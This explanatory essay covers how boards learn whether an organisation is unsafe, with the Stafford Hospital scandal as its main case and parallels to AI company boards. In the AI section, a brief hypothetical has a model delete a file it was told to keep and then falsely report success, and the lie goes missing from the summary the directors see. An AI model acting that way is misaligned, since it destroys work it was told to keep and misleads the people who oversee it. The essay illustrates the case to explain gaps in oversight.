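# Comfort-seeking and problem-sensing: how boards and senior leaders learn, or fail to learn, that something is unsafe

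## How a board finds out whether its organisation is safe

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for an organisation, and where the work is dangerous, as in a hospital, that responsibility includes safety. Directors rarely see the work themselves. They read papers about it, after other people have decided what to measure and what to pass on. Researchers who studied the English National Health Service (NHS) from 2010 to 2012 named two ways in which leaders deal with this difficulty, comfort-seeking and problem-sensing. Directors of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same one, because they judge whether a system is safe largely from test results that the company's own staff prepare.

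Boards and chief executives can know little about what happens on the wards. Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods interviewed 107 senior people involved in NHS quality and safety for *Beyond metrics?* (2015), and one chief executive told them that daily events at ward level tend to be "very invisible". Part-time directors are even further removed from the wards because, unlike a chief executive, they don't work in the hospital all week. Chambers (2019) records the judgement that the board of Stafford Hospital, the scene of a scandal in the 2000s, was largely unaware of daily realities and gave most of its attention to financial strategy.

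### Who sits on the board

An English hospital trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals. Its executive directors, who include the chief executive and the heads of medicine, nursing and finance, manage the trust full-time. Its non-executive directors are part-time members from outside whose job is to question the managers. Under NHS England's *Code of Governance*, which has applied since April 2023, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executives, and the same person may not be both chair and chief executive. All the directors make decisions as a single group and share the same liability, so a non-executive who is a retired banker is as responsible, as a director, for a failure on the maternity ward as the medical director is. Under the code, the board's responsibility for failures in care is "final and definitive".

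NHS Providers' *NHS leadership, assurance and governance* gives executives a system for getting things done and non-executives a parallel one for supplying the board with evidence of progress. In theory the second system is a check on the first, but much of its evidence comes through staff who work for the executives. Under the code, non-executives should satisfy themselves that financial and clinical information is sound, and boards should commission independent advice where an area is complex or high-risk. That advice helps only if the board already knows which areas those are. Under NHS England's *Assessing provider capability*, boards also assess their own trust, including its quality of care, for the national body that oversees them, so a board that is wrong about its wards can pass the mistake on to that body.

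In many companies, most board members are outsiders, and the chief executive may be the only manager on the board. At OpenAI, a board committee handles safety. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety test results for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, can delay a release. By September 2026, the committee belonged to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and covered all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. That month, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join it.

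The committee's strength is open to argument. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) attach weight to a rule that OpenAI's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, but they write that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Whatever its legal force, the committee can use that power well only when it knows of a reason to halt a release, and its briefings come from the executives whose product a halt would delay.

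Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service*, use two terms from social science to describe the distance between leaders and frontline work. Staff at the sharp end, such as nurses and doctors in a hospital, do the work directly. By analogy, the sharp end of an AI company includes the engineers who train and test models. Leaders at the blunt end set the rules, resources and incentives. The researchers treat the split as a rough tool because many people work at both ends. A surgeon, for example, may also attend board meetings. Leaders at the blunt end also help create the conditions in which mistakes happen. If they freeze hiring in March, a ward may be a nurse short in November, and they share the blame if the shortage leads to a mistake.

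### How news of a problem reaches the directors

Suppose a nurse on a night shift gives a patient twice the right dose of a blood thinner. The ward is a nurse short and the handover was hurried, but the patient comes to no harm. The nurse fills in an incident form, choosing "medication error" from one menu and "no harm" from another. The ward manager, who has thirty such forms to close, reminds everyone to check the chart. The trust's safety team adds the form to the monthly count. A quality committee, a small group of directors who review the detail for the board, sees that count next to several dozen others. The committee's chair then gives the full board a summary, which shows a total within its usual range. The ward manager closed the form without reporting the nurse shortage, which a director could have done something about.

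Nobody in this chain lied, and some filtering is unavoidable. In *The insightful provider board*, its advice to trust directors, NHS England accepts that seeing every metric every month would overwhelm a board. It also warns that summary figures can hide trouble in a single unit, and that the risk grows with the size of the trust. Martin and colleagues point out that people who record events know what others may do with the record, so the forms are not neutral either. Boards can also learn about problems outside this chain. The governance code says that staff should have a confidential means of raising concerns and that the board should review what comes of it. Relatives can complain, and a director can walk on to the ward and ask how the night went.

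In an AI company, information about safety usually starts with an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The test might be a set of hard questions about viruses or a mock computer network for the model to break into. The company reports the results of its evaluations in a document called a system card, usually on the day it releases the model.

Suppose an engineer reads through the records of an evaluation some weeks before a release. In three runs out of two hundred, the model deleted a file that its instructions told it to keep, then reported that the task had gone well. The engineer has to judge whether the model or the test is at fault. A colleague tidies the instructions and runs the test again, and the figure falls to one in two hundred. That figure goes into a table of forty results. A committee of staff reviews the table and advises the executives. The 2025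 version of OpenAI's safety policy gave a role of this kind to its Safety Advisory Group. The executives decide, and then brief the directors, who hear of a failure rate of half a per cent, which is below the company's limit. They don't hear that the model falsely reported success, which might have worried them, because the table had no column for it.

An AI company's directors have fewer ways than a hospital's to learn about problems from outside the reporting chain. When a hospital fails patients, their families can write to the board or to a newspaper. Before release, a model has no public users, so everyone who could contradict the official account works for the company, apart from any outside testers it lets in. Who runs the tests therefore matters a great deal, and that can change. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes one such reorganisation,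 in 2026. A director would need to know about it before comparing one briefing with the next.

### Numbers, remarks and two kinds of confidence

The terms for what reaches a board are easier to learn from an example outside hospitals, such as someone who owns six restaurants and cannot be in every kitchen. A hard metric is a routinely collected number, such as the fridge temperatures the owner's cooks write down twice a day, the infection rates a hospital board sees, or the test scores an AI company's board sees. A dashboard gathers such numbers on a single page or screen, often in red, amber and green. The owner's dashboard is a Monday sheet showing five kitchens in green and one in amber.

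Soft data are remarks, stories and observations that are hard to count. For example, a waiter might tell a restaurant's owner that the cook at the harbour branch has stopped tasting the fish. The owner cannot tell whether the waiter has noticed something no log would show or simply dislikes the cook. NHS leaders told Martin and colleagues that they had the same problem, because one clinician's complaint might be a one-off or might be true of the whole organisation. The researchers use a separate term, soft intelligence, for seeking out and interpreting such data.

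Reassurance is confidence that comes from hearing that things are fine, as when the branch manager tells the owner that the fridge works. Assurance is confidence based on evidence someone has tested, as when the owner puts a second thermometer on the shelf and reads it. NHS England bluntly describes reassurance to directors as "It's OK because the executive says so". A manager's good track record can make reassurance more dangerous, because nobody feels the need to check. For assurance, a director wants an independent source, proof of progress, and several kinds of evidence that agree.

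A number can reassure a board without giving it assurance. If the cook writes "4°C" in the fridge log every morning out of habit, without opening the door, the log provides only reassurance. The same is true of an AI test score until somebody has checked that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Part-time directors cannot check everything, and official guidance allows for this. The Scottish Government's *Being Effective* (2015) advises non-executives to aim to be assured "more often" than reassured, so they may still take people's word fairly often. Harrison (2026), after three years as a non-executive and committee chair, writes in *Board assurance* that boardroom debates about assurance are really about where knowledge comes from, how far to trust it, and what it leaves out.

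### Why warnings pile up unheeded

A single lost detail rarely ruins an organisation. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied how such details accumulate. In 1976 he published an analysis of the public inquiries into three major disasters, and concluded that all three had developed over years. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out a sequence in which an organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions to match. During the incubation period that follows, events that do not fit those beliefs accumulate while people fail to notice them or misread them. Eventually an incident exposes what has accumulated, and disaster follows at once.

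Turner gave several reasons why warnings fail to register. People fix on a visible problem, which he called a decoy, and miss a bigger one behind it. They dismiss complaints from outsiders, information goes astray in complicated situations, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. His evidence has a weakness, as Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, later pointed out, because investigators examine only the systems that failed. Others may accumulate similar anomalies for decades without a disaster, so a director cannot tell from the anomalies alone that one is coming. Turner's idea still gives boards a good reason to look into them early. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight.

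Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, examined where knowledge of the danger lay before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the firm that built the booster rockets, advised against flying below 53°F because cold could harm the rubber seals. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the firm's managers, under pressure from the space agency NASA, overruled the engineers, and that the shuttle took off at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

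Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch goes beyond managers giving in to pressure. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), which summarises her book, knowledge was scattered across separate parts of the organisation, and people had grown used to explaining away unwelcome test results. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure, information flows and relations with regulators hide problems without anyone intending it. Dixon-Woods and Martin apply the term to hospitals in *Organisational culture*. A hospital may send complaints to one office, staffing figures to another and incident forms to a third, and each office then has information that looks harmless by itself.

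In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan objects that deterrence assumes people weigh the consequences and choose, and neglects how the organisation shaped their understanding of the situation. If she is right, the threat of punishment will do less than lawmakers hope. Her later *NASA Revisited* describes a simpler failure, in which managers turned down a chance to learn more about damage to Columbia, the shuttle that NASA lost in 2003. Cameras had recorded foam striking the shuttle at launch, and worried engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage while the crew was still in orbit, but NASA managers refused.

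Safety researchers call the opposite attitude chronic unease, which means continuing to worry and look for trouble while everything appears to be going well. The hospital researchers had both attitudes in mind when they named comfort-seeking and problem-sensing. Leaders are comfort-seeking when they look for reassurance, trust favourable data too much and do not seek information that might challenge it. They are problem-sensing when they look for weaknesses in their organisation, using several kinds of sources beyond the required measures.

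## Stafford Hospital, 2005 to 2009: what the board saw and what it missed

The researchers who named comfort-seeking began their work soon after a scandal at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, and later treated the scandal as an example of comfort-seeking. Stafford was an ordinary district hospital with about 350 beds. Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran it and a smaller hospital at Cannock, which together served about 320,000 people. Between 2005 and 2009 the trust's board cut costs, balanced its books and won foundation trust status, which gave it more freedom from central government. During those years, emergency patients waited for hours without pain relief, missed doses of medicine and lay in soiled sheets.

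Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. The Healthcare Commission, the national inspectorate, interviewed more than 300 people for its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009). The government then asked Robert Francis, a barrister, to hear from patients and staff. His *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) reported that 966 members of the public had contacted him, most of them with concerns, though a substantial minority had only praise. Francis also chaired a public inquiry, which reported in 2013, into the outside bodies that should have noticed the problems. According to his *Press Statement*, that inquiry drew on over 250 witnesses and a million pages of evidence, and he made 290 recommendations.

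People with a grievance are more likely to come forward, so these accounts may make the hospital look worse than it was for the average patient. The national inpatient survey doesn't have that weakness, and in 2007 the trust scored among the worst fifth in England on 39 of its 62 questions.

### Savings, a new status and the four-hour target

Toni Brisby became chair in October 2004, and Martin Yeates arrived as interim chief executive in August 2005. They took over a trust with known problems. Inspectors had warned in 2002 that it had few nurses and poor clinical data, and had advised it to develop a more open culture. It also had a deficit of £2.15 million.

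In the spring of 2006 the trust set out to save £10 million in a year, about 8% of its turnover, and to cut at least 150 posts. How much of this was required is unclear. The strategic health authority, the regional body that oversaw NHS trusts, told the Healthcare Commission that its predecessor had required savings of 3.5%, which would have been about £4.4 million. On that account, the trust chose to save the rest to deal with cost pressures and its underlying deficit.

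The trust planned for two-thirds of the posts it cut to be non-clinical, but it had nearly 130 fewer full-time-equivalent nurses in April 2007 than a year before. It also closed beds, but it lost nurses faster, so the nursing workforce fell from 2.95 per bed in March 2006 to 2.44 two years later. The Commission found no evidence that the board had formally assessed how the cuts would affect patients. Francis found a document that managers called a risk assessment, but judged it superficial. While the cuts went through in 2006, the trust had no permanent medical director for about six months, and no permanent director of nursing for five of the year's last six months.

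The board badly wanted to become a foundation trust. Foundation trusts could keep their surpluses, borrow money and run themselves without direct control from central government. The regulator, Monitor, decided which trusts qualified and scored each applicant's finances. In May 2007 the directors heard that only a major increase in the surplus would raise the trust's score to the next level. By then they knew of problems in the emergency department and on the medical wards, but the minutes record no suggestion of spending the existing surplus on nurses. The trust later said that it had owed that money to the local body that paid for its services.

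Another pressure was a national target that no patient should spend more than four hours in the emergency department. Managers sometimes asked doctors to leave seriously ill patients to see people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the limit. Staff moved other patients into a small side unit to "stop the clock", although the unit had no nurses of its own. Receptionists with no clinical training made the first assessment of people who walked in, because there were too few nurses.

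Some of the waiting times may also have been false. In October 2007 a nurse reported that a senior sister had told her to lie about one. The manager who investigated accepted that the sister had probably said this, but decided that she might not have meant it literally and found no case to answer. Another nurse had told the manager that staff had long recorded inaccurate times to avoid missing the target. The emergency department's performance came up often at board meetings, but Francis found that the board never discussed the allegation, and the directors kept monitoring waiting times without knowing that a nurse had said staff were falsifying them.

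Monitor granted the trust foundation status on 1 February 2008. Within weeks, the Healthcare Commission decided to investigate the trust's death rates. When its inspectors visited the emergency department that May, they were worried enough to demand an urgent meeting with the chief executive. On 3 March 2009, shortly before the Commission published its report, Monitor used its legal powers to appoint an interim chair and direct the appointment of an interim chief executive.

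### What reached the boardroom

Directors often received good news. In July 2006 an internal assessment described the trust as proactive about older patients' privacy and dignity. The next month they learned that their internal auditors believed the trust had moved from the bottom quarter of trusts to the top quarter for governance, now that it had a register of assurances. They also received regular reports on savings, targets and the application for foundation status. The table compares some of the bad news with the information directors received about it, according to the Healthcare Commission.

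| What staff and patients experienced | What the board received |
|---|---|
| Patients went unfed, and nobody answered their call bells. | Complaint totals under headings such as "communication". The 2006/07 report showed a 7% fall overall, which masked a rise in inpatient complaints from 187 to 218. |
| Staff on three medical wards filed 515 reports of concern between April 2005 and August 2008, 191 of them about staffing. | Broad summaries. Nobody drew the board's attention to 93 reports of staff shortages across the trust in the summer of 2007. |
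| Infections with *C. difficile*, a bowel bug that can kill, doubled in early 2006. | Nothing at the time. The first annual report on infection control came in July 2007. |
| A seriously ill patient died in September 2006 after receiving the wrong infusion during resuscitation. | A report at a private meeting four months later. |
| Only 27% of staff would have been happy to be patients there, against 42% nationally. | The survey result, in private, in May 2007. The minutes call it disappointing. |

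Until mid-2005, a committee under a non-executive director went through complaints individually every quarter. People at the trust described this as time-consuming, but it let the non-executives see how serious the complaints were. Many were about basic nursing on the medical wards. After the committee ended, no non-executive looked at individual complaints. Instead, they saw reports that put 227 complaints in a single category, "all aspects of clinical care".

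Incident reports lost their detail in a similar way. In July 2007 a committee of clinicians and managers received a list that included surgical complications and treatment that staff had failed to give. That month the more senior committee, on which two non-executives sat, received the same incidents under the heading "admission, transfer and discharge". The trust explained that the senior committee got less detail because it had to cover every kind of incident. That is a sensible reason, but the two non-executives could not tell from the heading that the incidents included surgical complications and missed treatment. The Commission added that much of the NHS analysed complaints just as thinly, so Stafford's directors were not unusual in lacking detail.

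The Commission also relied on the board's minutes. Those for May 2007 had a page on marketing, another on the hospital laundry and one paragraph on the national patient survey. The board's secretary explained that she normally kept the minutes short but wrote more about finance and the laundry because Monitor would look for evidence of challenge there, so the length of an entry is poor evidence of how long directors talked. It is more telling that directors insisted quality had always been a top priority but could not point to any significant scrutiny of care they had carried out.

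Some detailed warnings did reach individual leaders. In 2005 staff on Ward 3 raised concerns, and the trust brought in an outside investigator, who found that nurses were not always cleaning patients or changing dressings and that nobody seemed to be in charge. Her report went to managers that August, and Brisby received a copy. He later told Francis that it would not normally have gone to the board, because it dealt with "operational issues at ward level". Francis found no evidence that anyone took effective action.

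In 2008 a 90-year-old former nurse spent several days on Ward 10, where she saw a nurse tell a patient who had fallen out of bed to get up by herself. She later complained to the chief executive and offered to come back and help feed people, but the trust turned down her offer on health and safety grounds.

### The directors' own account

The non-executives told Francis that they had understood their role and kept to it. Roger Carder, a tax accountant who joined in 2007, had learned on a course for new directors that the job took two and a half days a month, that he should read the papers and ask questions at meetings, and that "you should not be interfering with the executive". Peter Bell, who came from industry, said of the cuts that non-executives had to depend on specialists to tell them whether standards would hold, and that "we did rely greatly really on assurances that we got".

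In March 2006 the director of nursing assured the board that robust plans would protect patients while the trust reorganised its wards. Two years later somebody at a board meeting asked whether it had been right to cut nurses, and was told that the £10 million cut had not had a big effect on a long-standing problem. By then an independent review had found the trust short of 120 nursing posts.

Official guidance gives the directors a partial defence. The government's handbook for NHS boards warned non-executives against getting drawn into operational detail, and said they should not need to shadow managers just to find out what was going on. It also made the board responsible for the quality and safety of care. Francis thought the directors had kept out of operational matters too rigidly. In his view, anything that seriously affects patients' safety deserves a director's attention, whether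 or not someone calls it operational, and a director without clinical training may not understand an issue at all without the detail.

Visits to the wards did not correct the board's view of the hospital. Gerry Hindley, the vice-chair, told Francis that he regularly walked round the hospital, talked freely to staff and patients, and would have raised any concerns he noticed. Some directors did know that the trust had serious weaknesses, and Brisby listed them for Francis. Her remedies included a new chief executive and new committees, but Francis criticised the board for tending to treat starting a remedy as enough. Yeates was too ill to give evidence, but in documents that Francis obtained, he maintained that he had inherited a failing trust and turned it round, and that coding explained its high death rate.

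Most of the directors thought the Healthcare Commission's report unfair because it gave them too little credit for progress. Francis called this denial, but he did not believe they had meant to deceive anyone when they vouched for the trust's care in the application for foundation status. When members of Cure the NHS, a group of patients and relatives founded by Julie Bailey after her mother died at Stafford, finally spoke to the board, their accounts shocked the directors. Francis took this as a sign of how little the directors had heard about the complaints.

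### A death rate of 127

Before April 2007 the board received no information on how patients fared after treatment. That month Dr Foster, a company that worked with a research unit at Imperial College London, published a guide comparing English hospitals. It gave the trust a hospital standardised mortality ratio of 127 for 2005/06. The formula is:

ratio = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

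Observed deaths are a count. Expected deaths come from a statistical model that uses the outcomes of similar patients across England to estimate each patient's chance of dying. The model takes account of the main diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation and whether the patient came in as an emergency. The expected number is the sum of those chances, so ten patients with a 20% chance each add two expected deaths. A ratio of 100 means that deaths equalled the expected number, and 127 means that 127 people died for every 100 expected. Over the three years from 2003 to 2006, the trust's ratio was 125, the fourth highest in England.

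The trust replied that the likely cause was coding. Coders read each patient's notes and turn the illnesses into standard codes, which the model uses. Suppose an 80-year-old woman comes in with pneumonia, heart failure and kidney disease. If all three are coded, the model might give her a 30% chance of dying. If the coder enters only the pneumonia, it might give her 15%. If she dies, the observed count goes up by one either way, but the expected count goes up by 0.15 instead of 0.30. A hospital that keeps leaving out illnesses will therefore have a higher ratio even if its care is good.

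A review that the trust commissioned in early 2007 found that Stafford's coders were using inaccurate codes and recording too few secondary conditions. The coding manager was on long-term sick leave, the rest of the team worked part-time, and coders were reluctant to ask doctors about unclear notes. Outside auditors later checked 300 episodes of care from the summer of 2007 and found that 72% of main diagnoses and 60% of secondary ones were coded correctly, which put the trust in the worst quarter nationally.

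The same audit also gave reason to doubt that coding errors explained the high mortality ratio. Correcting them would have moved only 7% of episodes into a different payment group, below the 9.4% that auditors found nationally, so many of the errors were minor, at least for billing. The sample came from orthopaedics, eyes, children's medicine and ear, nose and throat, so it revealed little about the emergency medical patients who were the focus of the alarm. To bring the ratio down from 127 to 100 with the same number of deaths, better coding would have had to raise expected deaths by 27%.

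The Healthcare Commission tested the coding explanation by looking at crude death rates, the share of patients who die, which don't depend on how well coders do their job. Crude rates take no account of how old or ill the patients are, so a hospital in a retirement town tends to look bad. The trust's crude rate for adult emergency patients was significantly above that of comparable trusts in all three years the Commission examined. Its standardised rate, which adjusts for differences between patients, was also significantly higher, varying between 127 and 145 on the Commission's own method. Deaths were high for heart, lung, blood and nervous conditions, while planned admissions gave no cause for concern. Because both rates were high, coding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

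The trust could have examined its own care just as closely. It set up a group to review deaths, but the clinicians who volunteered had no standard form or method. They looked at 70 deaths and reported that most were predictable, with no problems in care. The Commission's experts then read about 30 sets of notes, including eight from cases the trust had already reviewed. They found at least one lapse in many of the sets, such as long gaps between doctors' visits or a failure to respond when a patient was getting worse. The trust's reviewers did notice that patients fasting before surgery were missing essential medicine, but the problem remained unsolved a year later.

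By July 2007 the trust's governance committee had accepted coding as the explanation, and the trust had hired a new coding manager. The board agreed to pay for more nurses in March 2008, when it already knew that investigators were coming. The coding badly needed fixing, but the explanation became a comfort when people treated it as complete and stopped looking for other causes. Whitfield (2009), in *Data blindness*, describes a trust that got stuck in disputes about coding and almost entirely ignored what patients were telling it.

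Later figures suggest that coding did matter. From July to September 2008 the trust's ratio for emergency patients was 79.7, much better than expected. The crude death rate among those patients was 7.8%, well below the rate for the same months of 2006 and 2007 but almost the same as the 7.6% of 2005, when the published ratio was 127. The comparison is rough, because 127 covers a full year and the model's benchmark had changed. Still, when a ratio drops that far while a similar share of patients dies, much of the drop must come from a rise in expected deaths, which better coding would produce.

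### The figure of 400 to 1,200 deaths

Excess deaths are observed deaths minus expected deaths. A draft of the Commission's report estimated them at between 400 and 1,200 over three years. The Commission left the estimate out of the final version, but newspapers obtained it. PharmaTimes' *NHS watchdog slams Staffordshire hospital for 'appalling' emergency care* (2009) reported that the care could have led to hundreds of unnecessary deaths. *First, do no harm* (2013), from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, still referred to failings that "resulted in up to 1200 deaths".

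Francis took advice from two independent experts and concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the ratio. Excess deaths are the recorded deaths minus the number predicted by a model, so the figure rises whenever the prediction is too low. It also depends on which patients are included, and in July 2007 Dr Foster accepted that the trust could count as below average on a wider comparison. The figure does not show which patients would have lived with better care. Some of those who died from neglect may have been among the expected deaths, and much of the suffering at Stafford did not cause death, so a ratio of 100 would not have shown that the wards were safe.

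Academics at the University of Birmingham, commissioned by the strategic health authority to examine the high ratios in its region, went further. They argued that the method was prone to bias and that differences between hospitals' ratios could not credibly be read as differences in the quality of care. If they are right, the ratio can't be used to rank hospitals, but it can still give a board a reason to investigate, especially when it stays high for years and complaints and staff surveys are also bad. Francis thought that Stafford's figures demanded a serious investigation of care, whatever their flaws. He also wanted hospitals to code in the same way and an independent public source for comparisons between them, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010).

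### How outside bodies reassured one another

At least four outside organisations had some responsibility for the trust, and each took comfort from another's work. The Healthcare Commission, which rated every trust annually, rated Stafford's quality of services "fair" for 2006/07 and found that the trust fully met the core standards. The primary care trust, which bought hospital care for local people, told the Commission's investigators that those ratings had reassured it. It also assumed that the application for foundation status would bring close scrutiny. The strategic health authority gave the same two reasons for its own confidence. In 2007 it had summoned chief executives in its region to explain their high mortality ratios, accepted Stafford's account without checking it in detail, and turned to hospitals that worried it more. The primary care trust felt it lacked the expertise to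 study the ratio and accepted the authority's decision.

Much of this confidence came from what the trust had said about itself. In October 2008, as its own investigators were finishing their work at Stafford, the Commission published a rating of "good" for the trust's quality of services. Because of the investigation, it had based the rating largely on the trust's self-assessment. The Commission and the NHS's insurer had also accepted the trust's evidence that it had adequate governance structures. Francis found that the trust was more willing to rely on favourable outside assessments than on its own assessments. A director who had doubts about the wards could therefore be reassured by a rating that was partly based on the trust's own claims.

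Reorganisation made the problems at Stafford harder to notice. In 2006 the government merged four primary care trusts into one and three health authorities into one. Neither new body received a proper handover about the quality of care at Stafford, though the new health authority did inherit a note on the hospital trust's finances.

The primary care trust's chief executive had asked about the hospital when he visited local doctors' surgeries, and had heard of nothing more serious than late letters. After Cure the NHS came to one of his public meetings, his organisation formally asked its two groups of local doctors for their views on standards of care, and the replies were highly critical. In April 2008 it sent a team to the hospital unannounced. The team found problems that the ratings had not shown, and the hospital had to act at once on staffing and clinical leadership.

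The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) looked at all these bodies, and at the local councillors' committees and patient groups that had also found nothing wrong with the system. It gave some credit for uncovering the truth to people who took the death rates seriously, but most to a small group of patients and relatives who kept complaining.

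## The study that named the two behaviours, 2010 to 2013

Francis described a single trust in detail but left open how far other hospitals resembled it. Every English trust faced much the same regulators and targets, so the pressures on Stafford's directors probably affected directors elsewhere too. The Department of Health funded a research programme that examined culture and behaviour across the NHS from 2010 to 2012. Dixon-Woods and colleagues introduced the terms comfort-seeking and problem-sensing in their overview of the programme, published in September 2013. Lancaster University (2013), which led the programme, announced that problems like Stafford's probably existed in other places, even if less severe.

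### How the researchers gathered their evidence

The programme had seven parts. One was the 107 telephone interviews that Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods also wrote up separately. Another was seven case studies, covering four hospital trusts, two improvement schemes that spanned several organisations, and a chain of general practices. For the case studies, researchers spent more than 650 hours watching work on wards, in emergency units and in GP practices, and interviewed 197 people, from board members to frontline clinicians.

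Other parts of the study covered far more organisations in less depth. Members of 621 clinical teams and 306 members of 34 boards filled in questionnaires about how they worked together. Patient groups sent back 715 survey responses, which the researchers discussed with patients and carers in two focus groups and ten interviews. The researchers also compared national staff surveys with patient surveys, death rates and infection rates, and read 793 sets of minutes from 71 trust boards.

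Using many methods helps because each can catch something another misses. A chief executive may sincerely tell an interviewer that safety comes first, while an observer on the ward sees a nurse searching for a working drip stand and the minutes show that the board spent its afternoon discussing the car park.

Almost everyone the researchers interviewed wanted to provide safe, good care, so a lack of concern for patients is a poor explanation for what went wrong. But quality varied a great deal, with "bright spots" and "dark spots" sometimes found within one organisation. A director who visits an excellent ward therefore learns little about the other wards.

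### Priority thickets

Leaders told the researchers that many outside bodies set them targets, standards and incentives, and often wanted the same information in different formats. The researchers called the result "priority thickets", meaning dense patches of overlapping or disconnected goals that take up a great deal of attention and money without giving anyone a clear direction. Few boards in the questionnaire study had set themselves clear, challenging and measurable objectives, and the clinical teams were generally even less sure of theirs.

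Suppose three outside bodies are worried about patients falling. One asks for the number of falls per thousand bed days, another for the share of patients with a completed risk assessment, and a third for a falls policy signed by the director of nursing. A hospital can satisfy all three without anyone asking why patients on one ward keep falling on the way to the toilet at night.

Some trusts reacted to such demands by adding their own rules, procedures and forms. Drawing on Michael Power's work on auditing, the researchers judged that many of these served mainly to show outsiders that the trust was complying, whether or not care became safer. Frontline teams complained about "blanket" policies that had little to do with clinical work. Some staff believed that the main purpose of much data collection was to make it possible to blame somebody later.

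Thickets of overlapping demands have proved hard to clear. NHS Resolution, the body that covers trusts against negligence claims, launched its Maternity Incentive Scheme in 2017 to reward ten "safety actions" agreed with other national bodies. Each trust pays an extra 10% on the maternity part of its premium, and gets the money back if it declares that it has carried out all ten. For *Seven lessons for financial incentivisation schemes in healthcare*, Martin, Akdur and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who ran the scheme or worked under it. National officials thought it had given trusts a single clear list, but local staff described it as another set of demands, with more than 170 sub-actions at its peak. One staff member counted over 380 "lines of compliance" from all sources. Another said that their trust had rushed through 11 guidelines for the scheme while other overdue guidelines,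 which might also have mattered for safety, waited.

Scandals add to the problem. According to DHSC's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), a report for the UK government's health department, the usual reaction to failures such as Stafford's has been an inquiry, followed by new organisations and more recommendations. Stafford's directors had already worked under many outside bodies, and their successors had to work under even more because of the response to the failures there.

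### How to recognise each behaviour

All this reporting gave trusts plenty of data. Dixon-Woods and colleagues distinguish data from intelligence, by which they mean knowledge of how well an organisation is really doing and where its risks lie. The trusts they studied worked hard to collect data but differed markedly in how much they learned from it and acted on it. The researchers introduced the terms "problem-sensing" and "comfort-seeking" to describe that difference.

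One marker of comfort-seeking is that leaders rely on a few sources of information, mostly the ones outsiders require. Problem-sensing leaders also listen to patients and staff, visit wards unannounced, and shadow people or briefly swap jobs with them. Some use mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary users of the service and report back. But Dixon-Woods and Martin later warned against mistaking activity for action, because a visit achieves little unless somebody works out what it revealed and responds. Staff may even become less open if they see the visit as an inspection or an empty gesture.

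Leaders in comfort-seeking organisations could also dismiss staff's concerns as "whining" or disruptive behaviour. A manager who has decided that a nurse is a whiner can attribute her remark about broken call bells to her character and not check the bells. Comfort-seeking leaders were also preoccupied with good news, whereas problem-sensing teams were wary of congratulating themselves.

The remaining marker is how leaders respond to a problem once they find it. Senior managers, particularly comfort-seeking ones, tended to attribute poor care to the behaviour and culture of frontline staff, while the staff pointed to short staffing, unreliable systems and weak leadership. Problem-sensing leaders often went beyond disciplining individuals and tried to fix the systems in which staff worked. The better senior teams did this while still holding people to account for their own work.

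Dixon-Woods and Martin want organisations to distinguish between failures of individual performance, problems that a better process would solve, and defects in how a service is designed and resourced. For the nurse who gave a double dose of blood thinner, that means asking whether she was careless, whether the handover needs a better routine, and whether the ward needs another nurse. Leaders in a hurry may skip these questions. *How not to waste a crisis*, a study of three hospitals, warns that a crisis can draw attention to safety and still be wasted if leaders rush to a solution. It advises working out with staff what the problem is before choosing a remedy.

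National staff surveys give a rough idea of how common blame was. Staff rated the statement that their trust "blames or punishes" people involved in errors on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement. The average was 2.75 in 2007, 2.67 in 2009 and 2.68 in 2011. Staff on average leaned slightly towards disagreeing, but the small improvement had stopped by 2011. These averages cover 309 trusts, so they do not show the places where blame was routine.

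### What the boards changed

If leaders are repairing systems as they are supposed to, their boards' minutes should record some of the repairs. The researchers searched the 71 boards' minutes from January 2010 to June 2011 for innovations. They counted as an innovation any process or procedure that was new to the organisation and that it deliberately introduced to bring significant benefits to itself, its staff, patients or the public.

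The researchers found 144 innovations across the 71 boards, or about two per board in a year and a half. Of these, 73 aimed to raise productivity and only 14 concerned safety, so at least 57 boards recorded no safety innovation. The total fell from 62 in the first six months to 56 in the next six and 26 in the last six. The researchers found this disappointing because so many hospital systems needed work.

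Clinical teams had different priorities. In a separate survey, 486 teams reported 183 innovations over six months, and the largest group of innovations aimed to improve patient care. The count for teams isn't strictly comparable with the one for boards, because only the teams were asked what they had changed.

Minutes are an imperfect record, because secretaries at other trusts may have written them with the regulator in mind, as Stafford's did. A safety improvement that a matron introduced without involving the board would not appear in them. The government was also preparing to reorganise the NHS during these months, which may have left boards with little time for anything new.

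The count is also hard to use as evidence of comfort-seeking, because a board can look hard for problems and fix them by hiring nurses or mending equipment, neither of which is a new procedure. A board that introduces five new safety procedures may only be adding to a system that already has too many. The minutes are decent evidence that boards put more inventive effort into productivity than into safety, but not much evidence of how hard directors were looking for problems.

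### A rise in complaints, handled three ways

Suppose a hospital usually receives about 30 complaints a month. In September it puts up posters on all 20 wards explaining how to complain, and in October it receives 45 complaints.

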